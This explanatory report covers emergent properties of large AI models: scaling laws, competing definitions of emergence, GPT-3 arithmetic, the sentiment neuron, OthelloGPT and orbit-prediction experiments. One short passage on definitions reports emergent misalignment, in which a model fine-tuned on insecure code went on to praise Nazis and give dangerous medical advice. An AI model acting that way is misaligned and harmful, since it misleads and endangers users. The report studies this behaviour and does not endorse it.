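# Emergent properties of general AI models trained on large datasets, and how they are discovered

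## What changed when models stopped being trained for one task?

General AI models are neural networks that developers train once on a very large and varied dataset, mostly text and images, and that people then use for many different tasks. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. The models have properties that nobody specified in their training, so people have to discover them in the finished model. Researchers often call these emergent properties. Some are abilities, such as adding numbers, and others are tendencies, such as giving answers that match the opinion a user has just expressed.

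Until about 2018, most machine-learning systems did one job, which their builders had chosen beforehand.

### A model built for one task

A sentiment classifier, for example, is a program that sorts sentences from film reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones. Researchers were already using machine learning for this kind of work in 2002, when *Thumbs up?* appeared, and the basic method has changed little. People collect sentences, often tens of thousands of them, and label each one "positive" or "negative". A neural network reads a sentence and outputs a probability for each label. A formula then turns the network's error into a single number, the loss, which for classifiers is usually minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct label. If the correct label is "positive", the loss on that sentence is 0.22 when the network gave that label a probability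 of 0.8, and 2.30 when it gave it 0.1.

After each batch of sentences, the training algorithm slightly adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its output, also called parameters) to lower the loss. When training ends, the builders measure accuracy on a test set of sentences they held back. These come from the same source as the training sentences, so the result applies to similar sentences but is little guide to performance on anything else. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, called systems made this way "narrow experts" and noted how brittle they are when the inputs change even slightly.

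Narrow supervised models can still surprise their developers in how they do their one task. A sentiment classifier, for example, might rely on a director's name that happens to occur mostly in good reviews. But nobody needs to investigate whether the classifier can also summarise an article, because it can only output one of two sentiment labels.

### A model trained to predict text

A general language model starts from text without labels. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of words. The network reads a run of tokens and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary (50,257 of them for GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019) as a candidate for the next position. The loss works just as it does for the sentiment classifier, except that there are tens of thousands of possible labels instead of two. For a text of *n* tokens $s_1, \dots, s_n$ it is

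$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(s_i \mid s_1, \dots, s_{i-1})$$

This is the cross-entropy loss. It is low when the model gives high probability to the tokens that actually come next, so it can be thought of as the model's average surprise. The text supplies the correct answer at every position, so nobody has to label anything and training can run over hundreds of billions of tokens.

Almost all of these models are transformers, a network design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token and revises it layer by layer. Components called attention heads let one token influence another. For each token, a head calculates how relevant each earlier token is and mixes in information from those tokens in proportion. For example, after "The keys to the cabinet", a head that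 draws on "keys" rather than "cabinet" helps the network favour "are" over "is" as the next word. Every layer runs many heads side by side, each with its own weights. The design also lets computers process all the positions in a training text at once, which made very large training runs practical.

Training a model to predict broad data in this way is called pretraining, and it is the first and usually the largest stage. Developers then tend to add two more. In fine-tuning, they continue training on a smaller dataset they choose, such as questions paired with good answers. Reinforcement learning uses scores instead of example answers. The model produces an attempt, a person or another program grades it, and training makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. The grader can be as simple as a check that code runs correctly.

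### From labels to prompts

Transfer learning, the reuse of a trained network for a new task, is older than any of these language models. Researchers in computer vision had long pretrained networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, before fine-tuning them for other tasks with less data. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) points out that the cost of annotation put a practical limit on the benefits of pretraining. Text prediction avoided that limit because it doesn't need human labels.

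In June 2018 Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues described the model now known as GPT-1 in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*. They pretrained a transformer to predict the text of more than 7,000 unpublished books, many of them adventure, fantasy or romance, and then fine-tuned it on labelled data for each of twelve tasks. It beat the best earlier systems on nine of them. Pretraining raised its accuracy on sentiment classification from 84.0% to 91.3%, even though the books had no sentiment labels.

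OpenAI also tested the model before any fine-tuning. To classify a review's sentiment, they added "very" to the end and compared the probabilities the model gave to "positive" and "negative" as the next word. Results from simple methods like this improved steadily as pretraining went on. OpenAI had seen a hint of this in 2017, when a single unit in a network trained to predict the text of product reviews turned out to track sentiment.

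Google followed with BERT in October 2018. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) selected 15% of the tokens in each passage at random, hid most of those, and trained the network to recover the originals from the context on both sides. To adapt the network to a new task, they added one output layer and fine-tuned it, which took at most an hour on one of Google's AI processors. BERT set records on eleven tasks. Its larger version scored 94.9% on the same sentiment test after fine-tuning on about 67,000 labelled sentences. Pretraining had become very useful, but each fine-tuned model was still a narrow tool, since every task needed its own labelled data and its own copy of the model.

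OpenAI trained GPT-2 without labelled examples, on 40 gigabytes of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Radford and colleagues then tested it with no further training, by wording the input so that the natural continuation would be the answer. To get a summary, they put "TL;DR:" after a news article. To get answers about a passage, they supplied the passage and the conversation so far, followed by "A:". On the question-answering test, GPT-2 matched or beat three of four baseline systems that had trained on more than 127,000 labelled examples.

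Its summaries were much worse, barely better than three sentences picked from the article at random. Their score dropped by 6.4 points when the researchers removed the hint "TL;DR:", so the hint did help. The model could also translate a little French, which surprised the researchers because they had filtered out non-English pages. In its public announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI acknowledged that results from prompting still fell short of specialised systems.

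GPT-3 came a year later. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) kept the method and increased the size more than a hundredfold, to 175 billion parameters. They also trained seven smaller versions for comparison. Their main subject was in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from the prompt while its weights stay fixed, so it retains nothing from the prompt once the prompt is gone. The prompt may contain only an instruction (zero-shot), one worked example (one-shot), or more, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot). Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether the model learns a new task on the spot or recognises one it saw during pretraining.

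Arithmetic gave the most striking results. The researchers wrote 2,000 random problems of each type and accepted only exactly correct answers. This is how often each model got two-digit addition right, in percent:

| Parameters | No examples | One example | 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.70 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 350 million | 0.65 | 0.55 | 4.10 |
| 760 million | 0.70 | 3.15 | 3.50 |
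| 1.3 billion | 0.85 | 4.00 | 4.50 |
| 2.7 billion | 1.10 | 12.1 | 8.90 |
| 6.7 billion | 2.54 | 19.6 | 11.9 |
| 13 billion | 15.4 | 73.0 | 55.5 |
| 175 billion | 76.9 | 99.6 | 100 |

All eight models were trained with the same objective on the same number of tokens, but six of them could hardly add. More examples did not always help, and the 13-billion-parameter model did better with one example than with fifty. The largest model got 80.2% of three-digit additions right but only about a tenth of five-digit ones.

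GPT-3 is unlikely to have memorised all its answers to addition problems. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for their 2,000 three-digit addition problems and found 17, though they searched for only two ways of writing a sum and would have missed others. They also noticed that wrong answers often came from failing to carry a digit, which looks more like a calculation error than faulty recall.

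The same model's performance on word puzzles was uneven. GPT-3 recovered about 67% of words that had stray punctuation between their letters, but less than 1% of words that were spelled backwards. It is hard to see how anyone could have predicted this difference from the training objective, and the researchers found it by testing the model on both puzzles.

### What scaling laws predict

Building GPT-3 was an expensive bet, and one reason for making it was that loss falls in a regular way as models grow. A scaling law is a fitted formula for that fall. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) set out such formulas for parameters, data and computation. The basic form, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives it, is

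$$L(C) = L_{\infty} + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here *C* is the amount of computation, though the same form works for model size or data. $L_{\infty}$ is a floor that the loss approaches as *C* grows, and for language, researchers usually attribute it to the unpredictability of text itself. They fit the constants *A* and $\alpha$ to the results of training runs. The exponent $\alpha$ tends to be small. If it were 0.05, ten times the computation would remove only about 11% of the loss above the floor. The improvement is small but dependable. GPT-3's training extended the earlier trend by two orders of magnitude of computation, and the loss stayed close to the curve.

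It is still unclear why the curve has this shape. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports power-law scaling in small transformers trained on random walks on a random graph, which contain no power laws. So the pattern can't come only from a special property of language.

Advice on how to balance model size and training data has also changed. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) covers more than 400 training runs and concludes that the large models of the time were trained on far too little data for their size. As compute increases, parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter. Chinchilla, the paper's 70-billion-parameter model, outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher with the same amount of training compute. According to *Agentic Large Language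 Models* (2026), many developers now deliberately use well over 20 tokens per parameter because a small model with extra training is cheaper to run.

The formula predicts a model's loss, but not whether the model can do the tasks people want it for. Someone who had the formula in early 2020 could have estimated GPT-3's loss quite well without knowing whether the model would be able to add 48 and 76.

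### Emergence and homogenization

In 2021 Bommasani and colleagues, a group of more than a hundred researchers at Stanford, proposed the term "foundation model" for what others call a general model. They summed up the change in two words. One was "emergence", which means that a system's behaviour is "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed". They described emergence as increasing in steps. In early machine learning, the method for doing a task emerged from examples. With deep learning, the features a network uses, such as edges and textures in images, also emerged, where engineers had previously designed them by hand. In foundation models, whole functions emerge. Their main example was GPT-3's in-context learning, which nobody had specifically trained for or expected.

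The other change was homogenization. By 2021 almost all leading language systems were adapted from a handful of pretrained models, so an improvement or a flaw in one of those models reached every product built on it. The Stanford group found the combination of emergence and homogenization worrying. Many products had come to depend on a few models whose makers could not fully describe what the models did.

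The order of work has reversed. To build a sentiment classifier, developers choose a task, train a model for it, and then measure one number. With a general model, they train first and find out afterwards which tasks it can do. A test set can't settle this, because someone has to think of a task before writing a test for it.

General models have advanced far beyond GPT-3's two-digit sums. The leading ones of late 2026 work as agents, carrying out long series of steps with software tools. They write and debug programs that would take a skilled engineer a day or longer, and they have proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. Developers deliberately train some of these skills, using reinforcement learning on programming and mathematics, so it has become harder to say which abilities are unforeseen. But people ask these models to do far more than any set of training problems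 covers, and developers, like everyone else, learn how a model will handle the rest by testing it.

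## What does it mean to call a property of a model emergent?

GPT-3's ability to add is a common example of an emergent ability, but researchers give different reasons for calling it that. Some mean that nobody programmed the ability or trained the model for it. Others mean that smaller models of the same design couldn't add. A few would call the ability emergent only if someone had looked inside the network and found a compact procedure for adding. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says confusion about the term has muddled discussion among journalists, researchers and members of the US Congress.

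The older sciences have no agreed definition of emergence. *Emergence* (McKenzie, 2025), a review covering fields from physics to sociology, defines it by novelty, meaning that a whole system has a property its individual parts lack. The shininess of a lump of gold is emergent because a single gold atom isn't shiny. The lump's mass isn't emergent, because it is the sum of the masses of its atoms. By this definition, almost everything a neural network does is emergent, since no single weight can classify a film review or add two numbers. People who study AI usually want a narrower definition.

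### Induced by training

Bommasani and colleagues' contrast between induced and constructed behaviour concerns only where a property came from, so their sense of "emergent" can cover an ability that improves slowly or surprises no one. It also covers every ability a network acquires, because, as CSET observes, people design only the network's structure and its training algorithm. A car is different, because engineers can explain what each part contributes and replace it with an identical one.

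What counts as specifying a property is less clear. Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position*, separate two readings. On one, a property is emergent if the model had no training data for it. They knew of no evidence that any language model has such a property, and of no method for tracing an output back to the amount and kind of text behind it. On the other, a property is emergent if the developers didn't realise that the model learned it from the data. ChatGPT's plausible but often illegal chess moves would qualify, because the web is full of chess transcripts. Rogers and Luccioni remark that training then becomes "a very expensive method to discover what data exists on the Web", but developers often do need to discover what a model has learned from data that no person could read in full.

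The newer term "emergent misalignment" also refers to unrequested behaviour, and implies no comparison between small and large models. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) recounts how Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, although the fine-tuning examples contained neither behaviour.

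### More is different

Another use of the word comes from physics. In *More Is Different*, Anderson (1972) accepted that the same basic laws govern all ordinary matter, but denied that anyone could work out everything else from them. He argued that large collections of particles have properties that need research of their own.

One of Anderson's examples is a series of molecules. Ammonia is a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the tip and three hydrogen atoms at the base. Quantum mechanics allows the nitrogen to slip through the base and turn the pyramid inside out, which happens about 30 billion times a second, so neither orientation lasts. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, flips at a tenth of that rate. Phosphorus trifluoride should also flip in theory, but nobody had seen it do so at a measurable rate. A sugar molecule of about 40 atoms never flips, and living things make it in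 only one of its two mirror-image forms. The underlying laws treat left and right alike in every case, but as the molecules get bigger, that symmetry stops being a useful guide to how they behave.

The flipping slows gradually, so the change of kind in this series doesn't need a sudden jump. When Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, applied Anderson's idea to AI in 2022, he used "emergence" for any qualitative change that comes from a quantitative increase, including gradual ones, and kept "phase transition" for the sharp ones. For example, a growing lump of uranium abruptly starts a chain reaction when it reaches a critical mass, while a growing population gradually becomes able to support more and more specialised trades.

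Steinhardt argued that AI had already gone through several such changes. Cheap storage made it practical to learn from data, faster hardware made deep networks practical, and larger language models could pick up tasks from a prompt. Another example was "grokking", in which a network that has memorised its training problems starts to solve new ones after much more training. Most machine-learning researchers forecast by extending trends, but Steinhardt pointed out that breaks in trends were becoming more common. This evidence is suggestive at best. Steinhardt admitted that the list was short and probably subject to selection bias, and the first two items are changes in what researchers could practically build, which is not quite the same as a new property appearing in a model.

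Physics also gives a reason not to treat a jump on a graph as proof of a new kind of behaviour. Water's density drops abruptly when it boils, but McKenzie counts liquid and gas as different only in degree, because the right changes in temperature and pressure can turn one into the other without a jump. Glasses, by contrast, acquire new properties through a smooth change.

### Missing in small models, present in large ones

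Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, adapted Steinhardt's definition into one that researchers could check. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They inferred that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. To apply the definition, researchers test a series of models of increasing size and look for performance that stays near chance and then climbs well above it.

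CSET notes that the formal wording mentions neither suddenness nor unpredictability, although the paper's argument relies on both. A professional basketball player can do many things that the same person could not do at the age of five, and got there through a long run of small improvements. The bare definition would call those skills emergent. Wei and colleagues would not, and in the public discussion of their paper they said that many abilities arise smoothly with scale and fall outside the term. (Whether the sharp rises they reported come from the models or from all-or-nothing scoring is a separate dispute about measurement.)

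Defined this way, emergence is a property of a family of models, and can't be identified by examining only one of them. Wei and colleagues accept that the threshold for an ability can move, for instance when developers train on better data. In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, the philosopher Vladimír Havlík (2025) imagines that developers had only ever built large models. Nobody could then say which abilities were missing at smaller sizes, so nobody could call any ability emergent, even though the large models would be exactly the same.

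### A simpler description that still predicts

The strictest definition comes from complexity science. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) defines emergence as a system organising itself so that a much shorter description is enough to predict it. For example, engineers can predict how water will flow through a pipe from pressure and a few other bulk quantities. Once they have those, the position of any particular molecule adds nothing useful. Moving to such quantities is called coarse-graining. Emergence in this sense doesn't require an abrupt change.

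Applied to a language model, this means finding a small set of internal variables that explain how the model succeeds at a task, so that a researcher could predict its answers without following billions of weights. Test scores can't establish that. Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions and expect at least some of them to hold:

- adding more parts produces a new internal organisation;
- the system passes a critical point, as in a phase transition;
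- the model makes use of compressed representations;
- it finds a new set of basic elements for encoding regularities;
- what it learned on one task carries over to different tasks.

One of their candidates is OthelloGPT, a transformer that researchers trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. Its activations turned out to encode the state of the board. They are cautious even about this example, because another study described the supposed board model as a large collection of rules of thumb, and they found only weak evidence that the network relies on it to predict moves.

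Part of their caution comes from a distinction between two kinds of system. In physics, simple, near-identical parts produce complicated results, which they call "knowledge-out" emergence. A quartz crystal produces a voltage when squeezed, for example, though nobody designed or trained its atoms to do that. A language model is a "knowledge-in" system, because training takes structured information from an enormous body of text and adjusts every weight individually. Sudden success in such a system may have an ordinary explanation. A computer program that is missing its final control loop starts working when someone adds the loop, but nobody would call that emergence. They argue that the more of the world the training text already describes, the less there is for emergence to explain.

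Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence. A pocket calculator contains many efficient methods and has long outperformed people at arithmetic, but it can't use a similarity between two of those methods to create a third. Intelligence, in their sense, means using coarse-grained ideas internally to solve a wide range of problems, often by analogy, as physicists did when they reused the inverse-square law for gravity, electric charge and sound. They think language models have shown emergent capability at best. This is hard to test from the outside, because their definition depends on how few ideas a model uses as well as on its results. When a model proves a long-standing conjecture, they would still want to know whether it did so by reusing a few ideas or by brute force.

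### Where the definitions disagree

An unwanted verbal habit is a useful test case because it is clearly not a planned feature. In 2026 OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explained why its models had started mentioning goblins. While training a "Nerdy" personality, the company had unknowingly given high rewards to creature metaphors, and the habit spread from there. According to *ChatGPT develops a goblin obsession after OpenAI tweaks personality settings* (2026), use of the word "goblin" rose 175% after the release of GPT-5.1, and the habit kept growing in later models.

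Here is how the goblins compare with three other cases:

| Case | Did training produce it unasked? | Did a change of amount become a change of kind? | Do small models lack it and large ones have it? | Does a simpler internal description predict it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | Yes | Yes, people could set a new task without retraining | Partly, it gets stronger with size | Not from prompting results alone |
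| Three-digit addition in GPT-3 | Yes | Disputed | Yes: about 1%, 8% and 80% correct at 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters | Scores alone can't show this |
| A pocket calculator's arithmetic | No | No | Doesn't apply | Yes, because engineers built it that way |
| Goblins | Yes | No, there were just more of them | No sign of it; the habit followed a reward | Nobody has shown one |

The calculator is an awkward case for the complexity-science definition because it has the simpler description that the definition requires. The rules of arithmetic predict its answers without any mention of transistors. Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge that all engineered systems hide their microscopic details like this, and that people rarely call such systems emergent, because someone designed them. Even the strictest definition seems to rely on the idea that nobody built the property in.

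An ability can appear suddenly as models get larger, and so pass the test of size, even when researchers deliberately train for it. Wei and colleagues' list includes eight-digit addition with a "scratchpad", for which researchers fine-tuned LaMDA, a Google language model, to write out its intermediate steps. The scratchpad helped only in versions with at least 40 million parameters. The list also includes instruction following. Fine-tuning on written instructions made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, but helped a model of 68 billion. Another group soon got the same behaviour from smaller models with a different design.

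### Whether to keep the word

Several critics prefer plainer terms to "emergent". Rogers and Luccioni suggest "learned properties" for anything a model picked up from its data. Krakauer and colleagues think "learning", "inference" and "compression" cover most of what people have called emergent in language models. The word can also mislead the public. CSET cites a television report that described AI systems as "teaching themselves skills", which was never part of any scientific definition of emergence. The word can also be mistaken for an explanation, but saying that addition emerged in GPT-3 doesn't explain how GPT-3 adds.

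Havlík argues that emergence is a real feature of deep networks. Each artificial neuron does a simple calculation, adding up weighted inputs and applying a fixed function to the total, but the functions are nonlinear and there are a great many neurons. Havlík cites experiments in which changing one starting weight by about one part in ten billion affected the trained network as much as drawing all the starting weights afresh. No known analysis can derive the abilities of the whole network from the behaviour of its neurons, so people have to train the network to find out what it can do. The philosopher Mark Bedau called this kind of case "weak emergence", meaning that nobody can derive the outcome except by simulating the system step by step. Havlík therefore treats sharp jumps, size thresholds and abilities the network wasn't trained for as different symptoms of one process, and objects to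 definitions based on only one of them.

Havlík agrees with Krakauer and colleagues that the shape of a performance curve is a poor basis for defining emergence. But Krakauer and colleagues want evidence of a particular internal structure before using the word, while Havlík would already apply it to deep networks in general.

Havlík's argument from sensitivity to the starting weights shows that nobody can predict a network's final weights, but not that nobody can predict its abilities. Networks with quite different weights can have similar abilities, and scaling laws would be useless if every tiny change led to a very different loss. The argument also applies to too many networks. Havlík's own example is a network that recognises cats, and Rogers and Luccioni, who grant that the philosophical notion of emergence fits large language models, point out that it fits a simple sentiment classifier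 just as well.

Still, the word "learned" doesn't separate what developers trained a model to do, such as a classifier recognising sentiment, from what it learned without being asked, such as GPT-3's ability to add. In the rest of this report, an emergent property is one that training produced without anyone specifying it, even if the training data contained examples. It can be an ability or a tendency, and it can develop quickly or slowly. The goblins count, because OpenAI set the rewards without choosing the habit. Programming skill that developers deliberately build up through reinforcement learning does not count, although side effects of that training can. Claims that a property appeared suddenly, or only in large models, need separate evidence.

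## Why does learning to predict data produce abilities nobody asked for?

The usual explanation is that the abilities help with prediction. Text and other data come from somewhere: a customer who liked a product, two people playing a board game, a planet moving under gravity. A network that can infer what lies behind the data so far has a better chance of predicting what comes next. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

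- Something that doesn't appear directly in the data, a hidden cause, shapes what the data look like.
- A network that tracks the hidden cause can predict the next token better, so its loss is lower.
- Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, so it favours networks that track the cause.
- Once a network tracks the cause, that information can serve other tasks that depend on it.

Nobody has to want the resulting ability or even think of it. But the later steps can fail, and some of the most useful experiments show how.

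### What tracking a cause is worth

Suppose that half of all film reviews are positive, and that at a certain point every review continues with either "great" or "dull". In positive reviews the word is "great" with probability 0.9, and in negative ones with probability 0.1. For convenience, we measure the loss in bits, using base-2 logarithms instead of natural ones.

A network that ignores the rest of the review sees "great" half the time. The best it can do is give each word a probability of 0.5, which costs 1 bit. A network that has worked out the reviewer's opinion from earlier sentences can give the likelier word 0.9. That costs 0.15 bits nine times out of ten and 3.32 bits the tenth time, so the average cost is

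$$0.9 \times 0.15 + 0.1 \times 3.32 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits}$$

Tracking sentiment saves about 0.53 bits on this word. Information theorists call that saving the mutual information between the sentiment and the word.

The network isn't given a sentiment label, so it has to estimate the sentiment, but even a rough estimate helps. If the estimate is right 80% of the time, the best probability to assign to the more likely word is 0.74, and the average loss is 0.83 bits. Training can therefore improve the estimate in small steps, because each improvement lowers the loss a little.

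But if sentiment matters this much for only one word in fifty, tracking it saves about 0.01 bits per word overall, and a small network may lower its loss more by getting better at spelling. The network could also get part of the saving without tracking sentiment, for example by storing a long list of phrases that make "great" more or less likely. Critics have often suspected that language models rely on such lists, or "surface statistics". Researchers have to look inside a network to find out whether it tracks sentiment or relies on stored phrases.

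### The sentiment neuron

The clearest early case is a unit that OpenAI found in a network trained on product reviews. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained the network on more than 82 million Amazon reviews, about 38 billion bytes of text. It read one byte (roughly one character) at a time and predicted the next. The network was an LSTM, an older design than the transformer. An LSTM carries a fixed-length list of numbers through the text and updates them after every byte. This one had 4,096 of these numbers, called units, and took about a month to train on four graphics processors.

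The researchers hoped to find sentiment, so they chose product reviews, which are full of it. To test for it, they ran the network over labelled film-review sentences and trained a simple classifier on the final values of the units. The classifier got 91.8% of the sentences right, compared with 90.2% for the best earlier result, which came from a combination of 30 models. A few hundred labels were enough for it to beat every previous system.

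The researchers had not expected the information about sentiment to be so concentrated. The classifier's training included a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful units towards zero, and when they checked which units still contributed, they found one that corresponded directly to sentiment. On IMDB film reviews, its values formed two separate clusters, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A single cut-off on this unit classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% using all 4,096 units.

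The unit also affected what the network wrote. When the researchers held its value at 1, the network generated reviews with lines such as "Best hammock ever!", and at −1 it produced lines such as "A waste of time and money." The negative samples sometimes contained cheerful sentences, perhaps because the training data had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star ones.

This fits the prediction argument well. The network tracked a hidden cause to predict text, and that information could then be used for a task the network had never trained on. The argument doesn't explain why a single unit held nearly all of the information, which Radford and colleagues called an open question. They suggested that the way an LSTM updates its units could encourage this concentration.

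The benefits were also mostly limited to reviews. On a test of how closely two image captions match in meaning, the network did worse than older methods. Radford and colleagues concluded that a model learns to represent what is useful for predicting its training data, and thought it unrealistic to expect a model trained on romance and fantasy novels to capture the exact sentiment of a review. A year later GPT-1, which was trained on novels like these, did well at classifying sentiment after fine-tuning on labelled examples. The fine-tuning and GPT-1's different design make the comparison inexact, but characters in novels also express opinions, and a better model may learn causes that have only a small effect on its data.

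### A board that the network never saw

Reviewers often state their opinion outright, so sentiment is not a very hidden cause. The board game Othello allows a stricter test. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the discs' current colours, which may have changed several times and which a list of moves doesn't include.

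In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, OthelloGPT, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares in the order they were played. The vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each playable square, and the network was given no explicit information that the squares form a grid. Because the moves were random, there was no strategy to learn, and the network could predict only which moves were legal.

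After training, the move the model rated most likely was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorisation as the explanation, the researchers trained another copy on data that left out every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. This copy still made illegal moves only 0.02% of the time.

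Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square of the board as black, white or empty from the network's activations. A linear probe, which can only add up weighted activations, got at least 20% of the squares wrong. A probe with an extra layer got as few as 1.7% wrong. Because this more powerful probe might have been reconstructing the board by itself, they also tried it on an untrained network. It got at least 25% of the squares wrong there, which indicates that the trained network had computed something about the board.

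A network can contain information that it doesn't use. To check for this, the researchers edited the activations partway through the calculation until the probe reported a different state for one square, and then let the network finish. If the network used this board information to choose moves, its predictions would now fit the altered board, and they did. Compared with the legal moves on the altered board, the edited network's predictions had an average of 0.12 errors per position, while the unedited predictions had 2.68. The method worked even for positions that no legal game could reach, which can't have been in the training data. For those, the average was 0.06 errors instead of 2.59.

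The linear probe had done poorly because of the choice of labels. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) labelled the squares "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead of black, white or empty, where "mine" means the colour of the player whose turn it is. With these labels, a linear probe read up to 99.6% of the squares correctly in the same network, compared with about 75% for the colours. Adding a fixed list of numbers to the network's activations was also enough to change its predictions, with 0.10 errors per position. The labels make sense because the rules are the same for both players, so a network that predicts every move doesn't need to represent the colours. But the researchers had to guess the right labels, and a probe for the wrong ones had given a misleading result.

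The network also has ways of predicting moves that don't seem to need the whole board. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of the game, it often computed the legal moves before the layer where the full board became readable. Few squares are empty by then, and most of those are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. Editing the network's internal representation of the board still changed its predictions in late positions, which suggests that it uses both methods. This partly explains why some researchers see a model of the board in OthelloGPT and others see a collection of rules of thumb.

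The basic result holds across several networks. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the test with seven language models, including versions of LLaMA and Qwen. It reports that the models learned the board layout, which could be recovered without supervision with up to 99% accuracy, and that they learned very similar features.

What a network tracks also depends on how the moves in its data were chosen. Li and colleagues trained a second OthelloGPT on about 112,000 championship games, which people played to win, and measured which squares influenced each version's predictions. The version trained on random games relied almost entirely on the squares that made the move legal, while the championship version also drew on many others, as a player thinking about strategy would.

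### Predicting planets without Newton's law

OthelloGPT shows that a network can track a hidden cause, but not that it will rely on that cause when learning something new. The difference matters for general models because people mostly use them for tasks other than predicting the next token.

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler predicted the positions of planets by fitting ellipses to their orbits. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravity that also applies to problems Kepler's method can't handle. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer trained to predict orbits would also learn the law of gravity.

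They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and trained a transformer of 109 million parameters on the planets' positions. It predicted new orbits almost perfectly, accounting for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. They then fine-tuned it to output the force on each planet, which by Newton's law is

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. The researchers gave it the true forces at 1% of the points on the orbits in our own solar system, and its answers for the remaining points were poor.

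They also trained it on the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and used software to search for a formula that matched its answers. The search found a different formula for each of five samples, and none was close to Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't involve distance. When the researchers gave a simple statistical method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found the correct law every time, so it was possible to pass the test.

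The force experiment is one case of a more general test. A few examples never settle how to handle everything else, so any learner has to favour some answers over others. This preference is its inductive bias. Vafa and colleagues made up many small datasets in which the answer depended only on the hidden state. In Othello, for instance, they flipped a coin for each board to give it the label 0 or 1. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each dataset of 100 examples and looked at its answers on new inputs. With $\hat m_D(x)$ for the answer to input *x* after training on dataset *D*, and $\phi(x)$ for the hidden state behind *x*, the two scores are

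$$\text{R-IB} = \Pr\big[\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big]$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - \Pr\big[\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big]$$

R-IB is high if the model gives the same answer for two move lists that lead to the same board, and D-IB is high if it doesn't automatically give the same answer for different boards. After rescaling, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

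A transformer trained on Othello, which made legal moves 99.9% of the time, scored 0.70 on R-IB and 0.62 on D-IB. An identical transformer without that training scored 0.71 and 0.84. Training on the game did not increase the network's tendency to rely on the state of the board, and may have reduced it. Four other network designs scored higher on R-IB after training but lower on D-IB.

Vafa and colleagues offer a plausible explanation: two different boards can allow exactly the same next moves, so a network that predicts legal moves gains little from telling them apart. The transformer's D-IB was 0.46 for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for pairs with different ones. When the researchers fine-tuned a model to reconstruct the board, its reconstructions often had some squares wrong but still allowed the correct set of legal moves.

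This is consistent with the OthelloGPT experiments. Probes can find a board in the network's activations, and the network can use that board to choose moves, even if it doesn't rely on it after seeing a hundred examples of a new task. Learning to predict moves also helped with another task, judging which colour had more discs on the board. A transformer trained on this task from scratch reached 75% accuracy, while one that had first learned to predict moves reached 96%.

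Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure with orbits to the experiment's design. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a separate token, so the network had to learn the geometry of space from scratch, including which intervals were neighbours. It learned this only roughly, and it couldn't work out gravity without being able to work out distances. Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead, and added noise to the inputs during training so that small errors wouldn't build up.

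The network then learned Kepler's method. When it could see the last 100 positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse with an $R^2$ (the share of variation explained) of about 0.998, but the force with only about 0.9. When Liu and colleagues limited it to the last two positions, the probes recovered the force better than the ellipse, with an $R^2$ of 0.999 for the force. Two positions are too few to fit an ellipse, but they give the planet's position and velocity, which are enough to apply Newton's law.

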